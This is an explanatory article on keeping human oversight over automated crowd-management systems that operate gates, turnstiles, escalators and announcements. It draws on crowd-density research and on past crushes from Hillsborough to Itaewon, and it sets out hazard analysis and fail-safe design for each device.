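# Human oversight of automated systems that control gates, barriers and signs in crowded venues

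## How these systems work, from camera to gate

Automated crowd management uses software to measure a crowd, estimate how it will develop over the next few minutes and help decide how to respond. It suits places where many people arrive or leave at once, such as railway stations, stadiums and festival sites. The simplest systems count people in camera images and display the total on a screen. More advanced systems also simulate the minutes ahead, and some can also operate devices (engineers call them actuators) such as turnstiles, gates, barriers, escalators, signs and loudspeakers. The crowd manager is the person responsible for keeping the crowd safe during operation, usually from a control room. Human oversight means that this person keeps real authority over what the software does to the crowd.

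### Density, flow and capacity

Density is the number of people per square metre in a defined area, and flow is the number who pass a line in a minute. The capacity of a passage is the largest flow it can carry. British sports grounds take their figures from the Green Guide, the national safety guide for such grounds. *Egress*, a page from the regulator, the Sports Grounds Safety Authority (SGSA), gives maximum exit rates of 82 people per metre of width per minute on a level surface and 66 on steps. A level corridor three metres wide can therefore carry at most 246 people a minute. It will carry fewer if the audience includes many children or elderly people, or if there is a food stall on the way out.

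The flow through each metre of a passage's width is crowd density multiplied by walking speed. At 2 people per m² and a slow walk of 41 metres a minute, that gives the Green Guide's figure of 82 people a minute. People walk more slowly as density rises, and beyond some point the loss of speed outweighs the gain in numbers. The crowd scientist Keith Still, in *Crowd density*, puts that point at 2 to 3 people per m², varying between events. Above that density, a passage loses capacity as more people try to use it.

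At higher densities, crowding reinforces itself. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen analysed video of pilgrims at Mina, near Mecca, on 12 January 2006, the day of a crowd disaster there. Where the local density passed 6 people per m², the local flow fell to a third or less of its earlier value. More people then entered than left, which raised the density and reduced the flow further. Unlike cars in a jam, which stop and keep a gap, the pilgrims never stopped completely, even at 10 people per m², so the crowd kept compressing.

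### How a crush kills

*The causes and prevention of crowd disasters* (Fruin, 1993) attributes virtually all crowd deaths to compressive asphyxia, rather than the trampling that news reports tend to describe. Pressure from outside keeps the chest from expanding, and the person stops breathing, sometimes while still upright. Working with Crowds' *Compression Asphyxia* attributes 95 of the 96 deaths it counts from the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster to this cause.

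Bent steel railings at the scenes of several fatal crushes indicate that crowds can exert more than 4,500 newtons, roughly the weight of 460 kilograms. In an Australian test that Fruin cites, three people leaning and pushing together produced 1,370 newtons, and five people in a simulated panic produced 3,430. *Pressure modelling/analysis*, a page on Still's website, quotes survival times of 15 seconds under a load of 6,227 newtons and 4 to 6 minutes under 1,112, which is less than the three people in the test produced. Force on a railing is not the same as force on a chest, and the two survival estimates seem to rest on one case each, so these figures are orders of magnitude at best. Even so, they leave very little time for a rescue once people are being crushed, and almost everything useful has to happen before then.

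Trampling does occur. Helbing and colleagues describe how the crowd at Mina in 2006 pushed people in random directions until some stumbled. Those behind could not stop, and others fell over the people on the ground. But there too the density came first, and by the time people stumbled they were packed so tightly that they no longer controlled their own movement.

People at the back of a crowd keep pushing mostly because they cannot know what is happening at the front. Fruin found that most crowd incidents show a lack of communication from front to back. People in the rear have room to move and press forward, and when the front ranks collapse, those behind mistake it for progress. This is perhaps the best argument for measuring crowds from above, since staff in a control room can have a view that nobody in the crowd has.

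### Where danger begins

No single number separates a safe crowd from a dangerous one, and the published figures measure different things. Some are planning limits. According to *The Impact Of Crowd Composition On Egress Performance* (2020), *The Green Guide* recommends an average of no more than 2 people per m² in general concourse areas and a maximum of 4 for people who queue or stand to watch. In *Static crowd density (general)*, Still quotes 4.7 from the same guide for standing viewing areas, and treats 5 as the upper limit for any such space. His complaint that the guide fails to stress differences in people's size matters more than the gap between 4 and 4.7, because four adults in winter coats take up more room than four children at the same density.

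Fruin (1984), in *Crowd dynamics and auditorium management*, related the physical effects of crowding to floor space per person. Converted to density, his figures indicate that people can stand without touching at about 2 per m², begin to brush against each other at 3.6, and may begin to feel dangerous forces above 5.4. He described a crowd at about 7 per m² as almost a fluid, in which shock waves can lift people off their feet and carry them three metres or more. Sustained densities of 6 to 8 per m² can hamper breathing, according to *A high-density crowd state judgment model based on entropy theory*.

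*Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (Gu, Guiselin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful measurement of when a dense crowd starts to move collectively. It uses film of the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona in four different years, when more than 5,000 people fill a square about 50 metres by 20. The average density rose steadily as the square filled, but only at 4.0 ± 0.5 people per m² did groups of hundreds begin to drift together in slow loops, without any signal or intent. At high density, each loop took about 18 seconds. Such a group can weigh more than ten tonnes. The same motion appears in footage from the start of the 2010 Love Parade disaster in Duisburg, at about 8 people per m².

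The Pamplona crowds were safe, so 4 people per m² marks the point where individuals start to lose control of their own position. This is below the density at which deaths might occur, but it makes sense as an operating limit. In *Crowd problems and crowd safety*, Still notes that international guidance agrees on significant risk above it.

Anyone who sets a density limit also needs to know the area over which the software averages. Helbing and colleagues offer a rule of thumb from Mina that the highest local densities are about twice the average, so a concourse that shows a comfortable 3 people per square metre on the screen may well have a corner at 6. At Pamplona, local densities reached up to 9 when the average was close to 6.

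### From measurement to action

*Essentials of an Integrated Crowd Management Support System* (Vizzari and Bandini, 2016) gives the fullest early outline of a complete system, covering each step from camera to gate. It observes that designers already used crowd simulation every day to compare floor plans, while control-room staff worked with cameras and controls that had no connection to it. It proposes connecting the two. It is a concept paper and reports no trial or simulation of the whole system.

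The chain starts with sensors, mostly video cameras, though Vizzari and Bandini expected other kinds to be added. Crowd analysis software then detects people in the images, counts them and follows their paths to estimate density and flow in each part of the building. Gu and colleagues have since suggested monitoring the same images for the crowd's slow oscillation instead of counting people. This oscillation becomes detectable while people are still moving by less than a body's width.

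These measurements feed a faster-than-real-time simulation, a model that computes the next few minutes of crowd movement before they happen. The coarsest models treat the crowd as a gas or a fluid and ignore individuals. Force-based models treat each person as a particle, with one simulated force pulling it towards a destination and others pushing it away from walls and neighbours. Cellular automata divide the floor into small cells and move each simulated person from cell to cell by simple rules. They are less exact about individual paths than force-based models but much quicker to compute, and they still give realistic totals.

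All of this applies only to a crowd that can still walk. Helbing and colleagues found that the simulation models of their day failed to reproduce the violent motion at Mina. Gu and colleagues found no correlation between local speed and local density in the packed square at Pamplona, although many models rely on such a correlation. A simulation can be useful for predicting when a concourse will fill up, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens once the concourse is full.

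The next stage is the control logic, or controller, the part of the software that turns measurements and forecasts into a recommended or executed action. In Vizzari and Bandini's design, it starts the simulation either at fixed intervals, for example a ten-minute simulation every minute, or when something changes, such as a rising flow at one entrance. It checks the results for signs of congestion and matches them to the floor plan to show where the congestion is, for example at the foot of the east stairs. It also gives the crowd manager possible countermeasures.

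In the last step, the crowd manager can send orders to staff. The system can also try to influence people by changing signs and making announcements, or it can block turnstiles and escalators itself. These actions are old. Fruin described in 1984 how attendants at Madison Square Garden in New York held people back from the escalator landings after a show and shut down escalators when necessary. He called this metering, which means letting people through at a limited rate, and warned that it creates a second crowd of people waiting, for whom the planner has to find a safe place. Software changes who decides the rate and how fast they decide it, but metering still creates a second crowd.

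Vizzari and Bandini wrote that crowd analysis and simulation had produced "abundant and significant results", but that the control logic still needed more work. The two prototypes they drew on, both for evacuations, suggested a module for this logic without describing it in detail. They also noted that users were generally supposed to be "in-the-loop", taking the final decision on each action. The usual assumption was therefore that the system would only recommend actions and a person would operate the device.

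The paper relies heavily on that assumption but does not specify what the crowd manager would see, how long there would be to decide or what the turnstiles would do if nobody answered. The software's task is also easier in an evacuation than on a normal evening, because nearly everyone wants to leave by the shortest route. After a match, some people want to catch a train, some want a toilet and some are waiting for a friend.

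Wijermans, Conrado and colleagues (2016) saw the same gap. In *A landscape of crowd-management support*, they drew up a similar architecture, with parts for sensing and acting, data mining, prediction and decision-making, and used it to classify 237 papers. They concluded that very few crowd models had ever helped anyone manage a crowd, and that earlier reviews had covered decisions about interventions less than sensing and prediction. They were less confident about simulation than Vizzari and Bandini, citing an earlier review that found the precise models too slow for live decisions and the fast ones too inaccurate. They hoped for "semi-automatic" support, because experienced people were still better at assessing a complex situation quickly.

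*PedNStream* (2026), which presents a new simulator for large networks of walkways, describes existing tools as typically built for comparing scenarios offline. Live control needs a loop in which the software forecasts the crowd's movement, adjusts an intervention, measures the crowd again and repeats.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Vendors and newspapers use the term "AI crowd management" for very different systems. The quickest way to sort them is by what the software produces, which may be a count, an alert, a forecast, a recommendation or a command to a device.

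Simulation is an established tool for planning stations. *Why Simulating Pedestrian Movement Has Become Essential for Modern Rail Stations* (Aylesworth, 2026), written for the simulation vendor PTV Group, describes its use to find bottlenecks and test station designs. These simulations forecast how a building will perform, rather than what will happen in the next ten minutes.

Most live systems count and watch crowds rather than control gates. In August 2026, Hyderabad police announced command vehicles intended to count people in a crowd and identify offenders by their faces (Farooq, 2026, *Hyderabad Police To Roll Out AI Command Centres*). The vehicles were still planned, so their performance could not be judged. In June, ahead of the Ganesh festival, Mumbai's city government had approved a pilot of AI-based crowd monitoring at major tourist and religious sites, according to Pudhari News'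 *AI Monitoring* (2026). Indian Railways went further and put a monitoring room into operation for the autumn holiday rush. *Railways deploy AI-enabled War Room to manage festive rush at 38 stations* (Thakur, 2026) says the room uses live camera feeds, AI-based systems and operational data.

Systems that alert staff are the next step up. France tried camera software of this kind around the 2024 Olympic Games. Concert venues are installing cameras and sensors that staff can program to warn them of crushes or calls for help, according to Hypebot's *How Venues Are Using Tech to Improve Concert Safety* (2026). That source is an enthusiastic guest article and gives no figures on how often the crush warnings are right.

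None of these accounts of live systems describes software that forecasts the next few minutes, recommends a gate setting or moves a device. Some venues may still use such software, since these are only a few news items and an operator may have little reason to advertise it. But the accounts suggest that a buyer who hears of a "proven" system should ask which of the five outputs has the track record, because years of reliable counting are little evidence of whether the same product should close a turnstile.

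### A station concourse after a match

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a station concourse has 400 m² of usable floor. SGSA's *Concourses* excludes stairs, landings, kiosks and other fixtures from usable floor, and an operator who includes them will underestimate the density. After a football match the concourse holds 800 people, and each minute another 200 enter and 120 leave. The operator has chosen a limit of 4 people per m² on average, or 1,600 people in total.

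The concourse gains 200 − 120 = 80 people a minute. After *t* minutes it holds 800 + 80*t* people, and the density is

(800 + 80*t*) / 400 = 2 + 0.2*t* people per m².

This equals 4 when *t* = 10. The concourse reaches its limit in ten minutes.

| Minutes from now | People in the concourse | Average density (people per m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 4.0 |

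The starting density in the first row is already the Green Guide's recommended maximum for a general concourse, so that row represents a busy evening. The limit of 4 people per m² is the guide's figure for people who are queuing or standing. If the rule of thumb from Mina also applies to a station, the most crowded spot reaches 6 people per m² after five minutes, when the average on the screen is still 3.

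The calculation also depends on 120 people a minute continuing to leave, which is about what a level passage one and a half metres wide can carry at the Green Guide's maximum rate. People move more slowly when a passage gets crowded. If the outflow halves to 60 a minute once the average density reaches 3, the concourse gains 140 people a minute from the fifth minute on and reaches the limit just before the eighth.

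On the simple assumptions, a simulation of the next ten minutes would show the density reaching the limit only at the end. If the crowd manager immediately agrees to reduce entry to 120 people a minute, the density stays at 2. If the decision takes five minutes, the density levels off at 3, provided the exits keep working. Either way, 80 people a minute who would have come in must wait outside the gate, where the concourse cameras may not reach.

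## What past crowd disasters show about gates, cordons and warnings

People can be in danger outside a gate as well as inside it. At Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield in 1989, an attempt to relieve a dangerous crowd outside led to the deaths of 97 people inside. Hillsborough and four later disasters offer lessons for anyone who wants software to open or close gates or make announcements, although software did not operate a gate in any of them.

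The evidence is uneven. Official investigators examined Hillsborough over decades, and a court and several researchers have examined the 2010 Love Parade. The inquiry into the 2022 crush in Itaewon, Seoul, is still under way. The best-known claim about the AI alerts at India's Maha Kumbh festival comes from an anonymous official. The cause of the crush at New Delhi station a few weeks later is in dispute.

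### Hillsborough, 1989

Two official investigations of the Hillsborough disaster reconstructed the afternoon of 15 April 1989 minute by minute, but they disagree about who opened the gate. The judge who led the public inquiry reported within months in *Hillsborough Taylor Interim Report 1989* (Taylor, 1989). The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates the police in England and Wales, published its findings in December 2025, announced in *New Hillsborough report* (IOPC, 2025).

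Liverpool were playing Nottingham Forest in a cup semi-final, and 10,100 Liverpool supporters had tickets to stand. All of them had to enter through seven turnstiles, each of which could admit at most 750 people an hour, according to the IOPC's *The Operation Resolve investigation*. Together they could admit about 88 people a minute, so admitting all the supporters would take almost two hours without a pause. Fences divided the terrace into pens. Behind the turnstiles, the obvious way forward was a tunnel marked "Standing", which sloped down into the two central pens behind the goal. Other routes led round to the side pens, but no conspicuous signs pointed to them.

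The police commander, Chief Superintendent David Duckenfield, sat in a small raised control box beside the terrace, with windows facing the ground and screens showing the terrace, the turnstiles and the street. The football club had a separate control room with a computer that counted people through the turnstiles and flashed a warning when any section came within 15 per cent of its permitted capacity. Taylor pointed out that the computer treated all the standing places as one section, so it could not show that one pen was full while another was nearly empty. The police did not use the computer, and the IOPC's *The events of 15 April 1989* found that Duckenfield did not consider the turnstile counts when he decided against delaying the match.

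By about 14:40 the central pens were full or nearly full, while the side pens still had plenty of room. Outside, more than 5,000 people were pressing towards the turnstiles. At 14:47 Superintendent Roger Marshall, who was in charge there and could not see the terrace, radioed for permission to open the exit gates. He got no answer and asked twice more, warning the last time that someone would be killed. Duckenfield, in the control box, eventually gave the order to open them.

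In the 19 minutes before 14:48, stewards opened gate C, an exit gate, 24 times to let officers through and to eject people, and no supporter got in. At 14:48 they opened it to eject someone else, and between 130 and 180 people rushed in before officers could shut it, according to the IOPC's *The first opening of Gate C*. Stewards opened it again at 14:52 for about five minutes, and more than 2,000 people entered.

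Taylor attributed the second opening of Gate C to Duckenfield's order. IOPC's *The second opening of Gate C* casts doubt on that, because nobody directly involved has ever said they heard such an order. A sergeant outside had planned to let small groups in through the same gate, but he had told almost no one. Mounted officers held back the crowd until the outer gates burst open just after 14:54. So the commander and the officers at the gate had separate plans, and neither knew of the other's.

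More than 2,000 people entered in five minutes, or at least 400 a minute, over four times the seven turnstiles' maximum rate. Nobody had warned the officers inside. The crowd crossed the inner concourse and went down the tunnel into the full pens. Duckenfield said later that he had expected people to stop briefly on the concourse to recover. Officers who knew the concourse recognised at once where people would go, and one sergeant told an inquest that he could have considered having the tunnel closed if he had known about the gate. IOPC's *Re-examining the opening of the exit gates* quotes Taylor's judgement that the failure to close the tunnel was "a blunder of the first magnitude".

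The crush suddenly worsened at about 14:55, according to the accounts in IOPC's *2.40pm–3.15pm*. That was eight minutes after Marshall's first request and three minutes after the gate opened. When the first people escaped onto the edge of the pitch, officers in the control box mistook it for a pitch invasion and asked for dog handlers. The referee stopped the match at about five and a half minutes past three.

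Police were not necessarily wrong to open a gate to relieve the crowd outside. That same afternoon, they also opened gate A to relieve pressure, but they alerted reserve officers to watch the people coming in, and IOPC found that this caused no problems. An automated system therefore needs to treat opening a gate and managing the space behind it as one action. It should offer to open the gate only after checking that there is room where people will actually walk, that the route to any full area is closed, and that staff on the other side know people are about to come through.

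### The Love Parade, 2010

The Love Parade was an electronic music festival in a fenced former freight yard in Duisburg, Germany. A crush there on 24 July 2010 killed 21 people and injured more than 500. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (Helbing and Mukerji, 2012) reconstructs the disaster from public videos and documents. Visitors entered a tunnel from either end, met in the middle and walked up a ramp to the festival ground. People leaving came down the same ramp. A smaller side ramp, meant as an extra exit, was hardly used.

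The ramp was too small for the forecast crowd, but that may not explain the disaster. Keith Still calculated for an expert report that fences had reduced the ramp's usable width to 10.59 metres. At the Green Guide's rate of 82 people per metre per minute, that width allows about 52,000 people an hour, while the organisers had forecast 145,000 in both directions together for the busiest hour. But Helbing and Mukerji found that the real flows were 30 to 50 per cent below the forecast, and that no significant queue formed at the narrowest point until police began to control the flow there. The earlier queue was at the top of the ramp, where arriving visitors had trouble getting past the crowd and the slow-moving music trucks.

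Surveillance cameras, police filming the ramp from above and a police helicopter gave many people a view of parts of this. Sharing what they saw was much harder. The organisers said their police liaison officer had no working radio or phone. The mobile network was overloaded from about 15:30, the ramp had no working loudspeakers, and the police were changing shifts just as the situation began to deteriorate.

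The crowd manager asked for police support at 15:16 or earlier. By about 15:40 they had agreed to close the entrances for around ten minutes so that the jam at the top could clear. The police also decided to form cordons, lines of officers standing across the route. The police report gives these times:

| Cordon | Held | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Western tunnel | 15:50–16:20 | Stop arrivals from the west |
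| Eastern tunnel | 15:57–16:16 | Stop arrivals from the east |
| Middle of the ramp | 16:01–16:24 | Keep people who were leaving from reaching the tunnel cordons from behind |
| Top of the ramp | from 16:31 | Stop people leaving by the main ramp and send arrivals up the grass slopes |

The plan depended on the jam clearing in ten minutes and the entrances staying closed, and neither happened. At about 16:00, conditions in front of the entrances became critical. A police officer told staff to open the western entrance, and they also opened the eastern one from time to time. More people walked into the tunnels and pressed against the cordons there, which the police then had to abandon. The cordon on the ramp was still in place, and the ramp filled with arriving visitors below it and people who wanted to go home above it. When the police removed it at 16:24, the two crowds blocked each other.

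At 16:31 staff opened a fence to let an emergency vehicle through, and hundreds more people went in. Videos show the crowd being thrown about from roughly 16:34, the same violent motion that Helbing and colleagues had described at Mina. The police first received reports of deaths at 17:02. The first violent motion came half an hour after the ramp cordon began, a much longer interval than at Hillsborough. Helbing and Mukerji think that police could probably still have cleared the ramp at about 16:25 if they had been able to speak to the crowd. By then people were climbing a pole and a narrow staircase to get out. The police may have mistaken them for impatient visitors storming the festival, as police at Hillsborough mistook people escaping for a pitch invasion.

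The criminal trial ended in 2020 without a verdict on anyone's guilt. In Landgericht Duisburg's *Loveparade-Strafverfahren eingestellt* (2020), the regional court named ten causes that acted together, including the unsuitable site, the ramp cordon and the opening of entrances despite orders to keep them closed. The court's expert, Professor Gerlach, had earlier taken the preliminary view that the ramp cordon was the immediate trigger, though not the only cause. Helbing and Mukerji put more weight on how the problems made each other worse, but their account and the court's describe the same failure of coordination. According to Landgericht Duisburg's *Loveparade-Strafverfahren* (2019), people in charge, whom the judge's note calls "Regler" (a German engineering term for controllers), sometimes based decisions on what was happening immediately around them rather than on the state of the whole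 system.

An automated system could easily repeat this if each gate had its own controller, designed to protect only the area in front of it. All devices that affect the same space need to share data about it, including which gates staff have opened by hand. Before recommending a closure, the system should show how long it can last, where people moving in each direction will wait, and in what order to reopen everything.

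### Itaewon, 2022

On 29 October 2022 a Halloween crowd filled the nightlife district of Itaewon in Seoul, and people died in a narrow sloping alley. The official toll is now 160, after the government added a bar owner who had helped with the rescue and was found dead in April 2026 (Han 2026, *Itaewon crowd crush death toll rises to 160*). Some sources still give the older figure of 159, including Yu (2026), *On this day in Korea*, which also counts 195 injured.

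This was a public street, with no entrance gate and no organiser counting people in. *We Might Be Crushed to Death* (Park, 2026) reports interim findings by the special investigation commission that emergency services received 11 telephone warnings and sent nobody. The police had said in 2022 that officers went out in response to four of the calls, so the claim that nobody was sent may still be contested. Transcripts released by the police put the first call at 18:34, more than three and a half hours before the crush, which is by far the longest warning in any of these cases.

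Few people were in a position to use it. A government audit found that the police had deployed no security in Itaewon because they were managing rallies near the presidential office, according to The Asia Business Daily's *No Security Deployed in Itaewon Due to Presidential Office Rally Management*. Two of the five staff assigned to the district's situation room, including the disaster management officer, were out removing flyers from a wall. A colleague who had stayed behind took calls about the crush but did nothing until the interior ministry sent an alert.

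The commission has also identified a weak command structure and delays in passing on instructions, according to the Seoul newspaper 서울신문 in *이태원 구조 도왔던 아들… 4년간 트라우마 겪다 세상 등져* (2026). These findings are provisional because the commission's work continues until September 2027 (Hyun, *'44 minutes before rescuers reached her'*, 2026).

A system needs a rule about who must respond to a warning, because a screen that only displayed a density warning would have added little to those 11 calls. Every serious warning, whether from a camera or a caller, should go to a named person who must accept or reject it. If that person does not answer within a set time, the warning should go to someone more senior. It also makes sense to put emergency calls on the same map as the camera data, because a caller can describe difficulty breathing long before a camera shows anything unusual.

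### The Maha Kumbh, January 2025

The Maha Kumbh is a Hindu bathing festival in Prayagraj, India, that draws hundreds of millions of people over six weeks. In 2025 the organisers heavily promoted their use of AI. They had about 2,760 cameras, as well as drones, and software that estimated crowd numbers and alerted staff to surges, fires and people crossing barricades. The software only gave advice, which people had to act on. Before dawn on 29 January a crush killed nearly 40 people, according to Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025). The state government later settled on 37 deaths, but BBC reporters who traced victims' families counted at least 82.

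A senior administrative official, who did not give a name, told Context that the cameras had sent timely alerts "from every junction", but that too few police were on the ground to stop a jam from forming. A police official, who also did not give a name, said that a second crush began across the river while officers were rushing to the first, and that few officers were on that side to control it.

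These statements deserve some caution. The administration had promoted the technology heavily, and a shortage of police is a less embarrassing explanation than a failure of the system. The official gave no times, so "timely" could have meant two minutes or forty. If alerts were coming from every junction, the staff may have had no way to tell which mattered most. The police officer who ran the control centre said only that the AI was "also learning" and that they would review its performance after the festival.

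Still, if the two officials are right, the system had a lot of information about the crowd but very little about the people who were supposed to respond. Such systems should therefore track staff as well as visitors. When a system recommends sending 20 officers to a riverbank, it should show how long they will take to get there and which area will be short of officers once they leave.

The Duisburg disaster also suggests that when such software alerts staff to people crossing a barricade, it should warn that these people may be escaping a crush, because staff who expect trespassers will tend to push them back.

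### New Delhi station, February 2025

On 15 February 2025 a crush at New Delhi railway station killed 18 people, many of them on their way to the same festival. Delhi Police blamed confusion between two trains with similar names. They said passengers waiting for the Prayagraj Express heard an announcement for the Prayagraj Special at another platform and hurried towards it. Railway officials denied that any train had changed platform. In August the railway minister told parliament that a large load had fallen from a passenger's head on the footbridge stairs and that people had tripped.

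These explanations are compatible. An announcement could have brought too many people onto the stairs, and a falling load could then have made the first of them trip. But the role of the announcement remains unsettled, and without an agreed sequence of events, nobody can say how many minutes the staff had.

Hillsborough provides firmer evidence about announcements. Taylor records that at 14:15 a loudspeaker message asked people in the two central pens to move forward and make room for others, although the side pens were nearly empty. Half an hour later, messages asking the crowd outside to stop pushing had little effect. So an announcement can help fill the wrong area while people can still move, and have almost no effect once they are packed together.

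This is a good reason to give loudspeakers and signs the same checks as gates. Before the system broadcasts a message, it should predict who will hear it, who might wrongly think it applies to them, and which stairs or passages they will take. A train announcement that sends 600 people up one staircase is a crowd-control action even if timetable software triggers it automatically.

### Would earlier counting or automatic closure have saved lives?

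Most of these requirements make a system more cautious, but the same disasters could also support letting it act on its own. People overlooked counts, gave orders that nobody heard and left telephone warnings unanswered, so perhaps a machine should have counted the crowd and closed the gates without waiting for human approval.

The Maha Kumbh comes closest to testing the first half of this idea, because counting and alerts were already in place and people still died. The disaster shows that earlier counting is not enough by itself. The alerts may still have prevented other crushes during the festival, but there would be no record of those.

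Itaewon had no gates to close. Automatic counting might still have helped, since a control room may take a rising count more seriously than a worried caller, and the police might have sent officers earlier in the evening. But callers had already given hours of warning, and with no officers assigned to the area, the police might not have acted on an accurate count either.

Even if a falling load started the New Delhi accident, fewer people would probably have fallen on a less crowded staircase, so the case for earlier closure does not depend entirely on which explanation is right. A system that monitored the stairs could have held passengers back at the station entrance. The railway evidently sees some value in holding passengers back, because it has since planned permanent holding areas outside dozens of busy stations.

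At the Love Parade, a count of everyone on the festival ground would not have revealed the danger on the ramp. Helbing and Mukerji estimate that the ground never held more than about 175,000 people, against a permitted 250,000. According to Landgericht Duisburg, Gerlach thought that far fewer people would very probably have been below the ramp cordon if the entrances had stayed closed, which supports automatic closure. But people waiting outside those entrances had reported trouble breathing as early as 13:40, so closing the gates automatically, without checking conditions outside, might have led to deaths in the street instead.

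A safer closure would have started much further away. Landgericht Duisburg listed stopping the trains into the city among the measures that, even on the day, could have prevented the disaster or made it less severe. Gerlach later used extensive computer simulations to study the police cordons, as Landgericht Duisburg (2018) reported. A quick simulation at 15:45 could perhaps have shown that the ramp would trap people on both sides, but only if it had included the people leaving and the entrances reopening.

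Hillsborough offers the best case for automation. In 1985 the police proposed a layout in which each group of turnstiles served its own area of the ground, so that staff could close an area's turnstiles when it was full. The club rejected the proposal because of the cost. According to the IOPC, the structural engineer John Cutlack thought it "quite possible" that the disaster would not have had the same consequences with this layout.

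Even simple arithmetic could have helped on the day. At around 14:30 Duckenfield's deputy told him that everyone would be inside by the 15:00 kick-off. By 14:45 more than 5,000 people were still outside. If about two in five had standing tickets, the same share as among all Liverpool ticket-holders, then about 2,100 people needed the seven terrace turnstiles. At a combined 88 a minute, admitting them would have taken 24 minutes, until about 15:09, even if nobody else arrived and the crush did not slow the turnstiles. The useful recommendation would have been to delay the match, which did not require opening a gate.

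Automatic closure of the turnstiles is harder to defend. It would have kept more people in the crush outside without stopping anyone from coming through gate C. The software's limit would probably also have been wrong. IOPC reports that the terrace's safety certificate was based on a capacity of 7,200, but that Cutlack later calculated a safe figure of 3,089. A controller using the certified limit would have kept admitting people long after it should have stopped.

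Closing the tunnel was different because supporters had somewhere else to go. The inquests heard that it would have diverted them towards the emptier side pens, according to BBC's *Hillsborough disaster*. A system that measured each pen separately and closed the tunnel at 14:40 would probably have saved lives, especially if staff had directed people to the side pens. By 14:54, closing it could have killed people. Supporters were coming down the slope so fast that some felt their feet leave the ground, and a barrier across the tunnel would have stopped those in front while the people behind kept coming.

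## What each device can do wrong and how it should fail

A device's safety depends on when and where it acts, as with a barrier across the Hillsborough tunnel. Before connecting software to any device, an operator therefore needs to list everything the software can control and what happens if each item acts wrongly, acts late or does nothing.

### Listing the devices

The list of devices the software can control should be based on the wiring and the network, rather than the vendor's brochure. Somebody has to trace each command from the software to the motor, lock or screen it operates, including any indirect routes. If the crowd software can write to the timetable system, and the timetable system triggers platform announcements, the crowd software can operate the loudspeakers.

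Each entry should record who else can operate the device, how long it takes to move, and whether it reports its real position or only the last command it received. If it reports only commands, a gate that a steward has propped open will still appear closed on the screen. The entry should also record what the device does when it loses power, when it loses the network and when the software freezes. The device may respond differently to each failure, and the surest way to find out is to cause each one while the building is empty.

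System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard-analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is useful for the next step. The analyst takes each command and asks how it could cause harm if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or maintains it for too long or too short a time. Duration is easy to forget with crowds, because a closure that helps for three minutes can be dangerous after ten. A simplified analysis for a station or stadium might look like this:

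| Device and purpose | Harm if it acts wrongly | Harm if it acts late or not at all | Can staff undo it? | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnstile or entrance gate: limit entry | Closing builds a crowd outside; opening overfills the space inside | The space inside passes its limit | Partly; reopening releases everyone who was waiting | Free to leave; for entry, the last rate until staff take over |
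| Escape door: let people out | Locking it traps people | People press against the door | Yes, if it unlocks at once | Unlocked for people leaving |
| Movable barrier: close or divide a route | It traps people or cuts off their way back | Opposing streams meet | Hardly, once people are leaning on it | Stationary, with a section that staff can open by hand |
| Escalator, stopping: protect a full landing | Riders fall, or a loaded escalator runs away | Riders pile up on the landing | No, once somebody has fallen | Outbound: running while the landing is clear. Inbound: a slow stop after a warning |
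| Escalator, reversing: add capacity one way | It carries riders towards people coming the other way | A queue forms at the stairs | Only after it is empty again | Current direction |
| Sign or departure board: redirect people | It sends them to a full or closed area | They keep walking towards the congestion | Only for people who have not yet passed it | Standard directions |
| Loudspeaker: redirect or inform people | The wrong group moves | People at the back keep pushing | Partly, with a correction | Silent, except for emergency messages |

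### How closing a gate fills the forecourt

The first row of the table matters most in the station example from the first section. Suppose the street gates open onto a forecourt of 600 m² where 600 people are already standing. As before, 200 people a minute want to enter, the concourse holds 800, and 120 a minute leave it by train.

If the software closes the gates, all 200 people a minute stay in the forecourt. After *t* minutes its density is

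(600 + 200*t*) / 600 people per m²,

which reaches 3 when *t* = 6. If the gates instead admit 120 people a minute, only 80 a minute join the crowd outside. The density is then (600 + 80*t*) / 600, and reaches 3 after 15 minutes.

| Minutes from now | Closed: forecourt | Closed: concourse | Metered: forecourt | Metered: concourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 people (1.0 per m²) | 800 (2.0) | 600 (1.0) | 800 (2.0) |
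| 3 | 1,200 (2.0) | 440 (1.1) | 840 (1.4) | 800 (2.0) |
| 6 | 1,800 (3.0) | 80 (0.2) | 1,080 (1.8) | 800 (2.0) |
| 15 | over the limit | empty | 1,800 (3.0) | 800 (2.0) |

After six minutes of full closure, 1,800 people are standing outside an almost empty concourse. A controller that measured only the concourse would register this as a success. The forecourt's density of 3 people per m² is an average, and the most crowded part, probably right in front of the gates, could be at twice that.

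Fully reopening the gates after a closure can overfill the concourse. If the gates can pass 400 people a minute when fully open, the concourse gains 280 people a minute and goes from 80 people to its limit of 1,600 in about five and a half minutes. The software therefore needs a set rate for reopening the gates as well as for closing them.

With metering, the two spaces together still gain 80 people a minute, so the 15 minutes are useful mainly as time to act further away, such as by holding people at the stadium. Bruijl (2022), in *Influencing the Crowd*, simulated this kind of problem for Amsterdam's Bijlmer ArenA station, which serves a football stadium and two concert venues. Barriers outside moved the high densities out of the station, so they suited only places with enough space for people to wait. Spreading departures over a longer time improved all five of the study's measures, though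 Bruijl did not examine how to persuade people to leave later. The model matched the measured flows rather poorly, so the direction of these effects is more credible than their size.

### When failing open is wrong

A device fails open if it opens when it loses power or control. This is right for an escape route, because people should be able to get out of a building without electricity. At the entrance to a full concourse, failing open can cause dangerous crowding by letting in the people waiting outside.

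The solution is to treat entry and exit separately. The Ontario Building Code requires that powered fare gates and turnstiles on an escape route from a rapid transit station can be released to move freely "in the direction of egress". The UK government's fire guidance for England, *Approved Document B Volume 2* (2019), gives designers two options for turnstiles across escape routes. They can use automatic doors with a fail-safe opening mechanism, or put ordinary swing doors of the required width immediately beside the turnstile.

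Swing doors suit a metered entrance better, because anyone inside can push the door and leave while the turnstile stays locked against people coming in. But an open exit door also lets people in, as gate C did at Hillsborough, so it needs a steward whenever a crowd is waiting outside.

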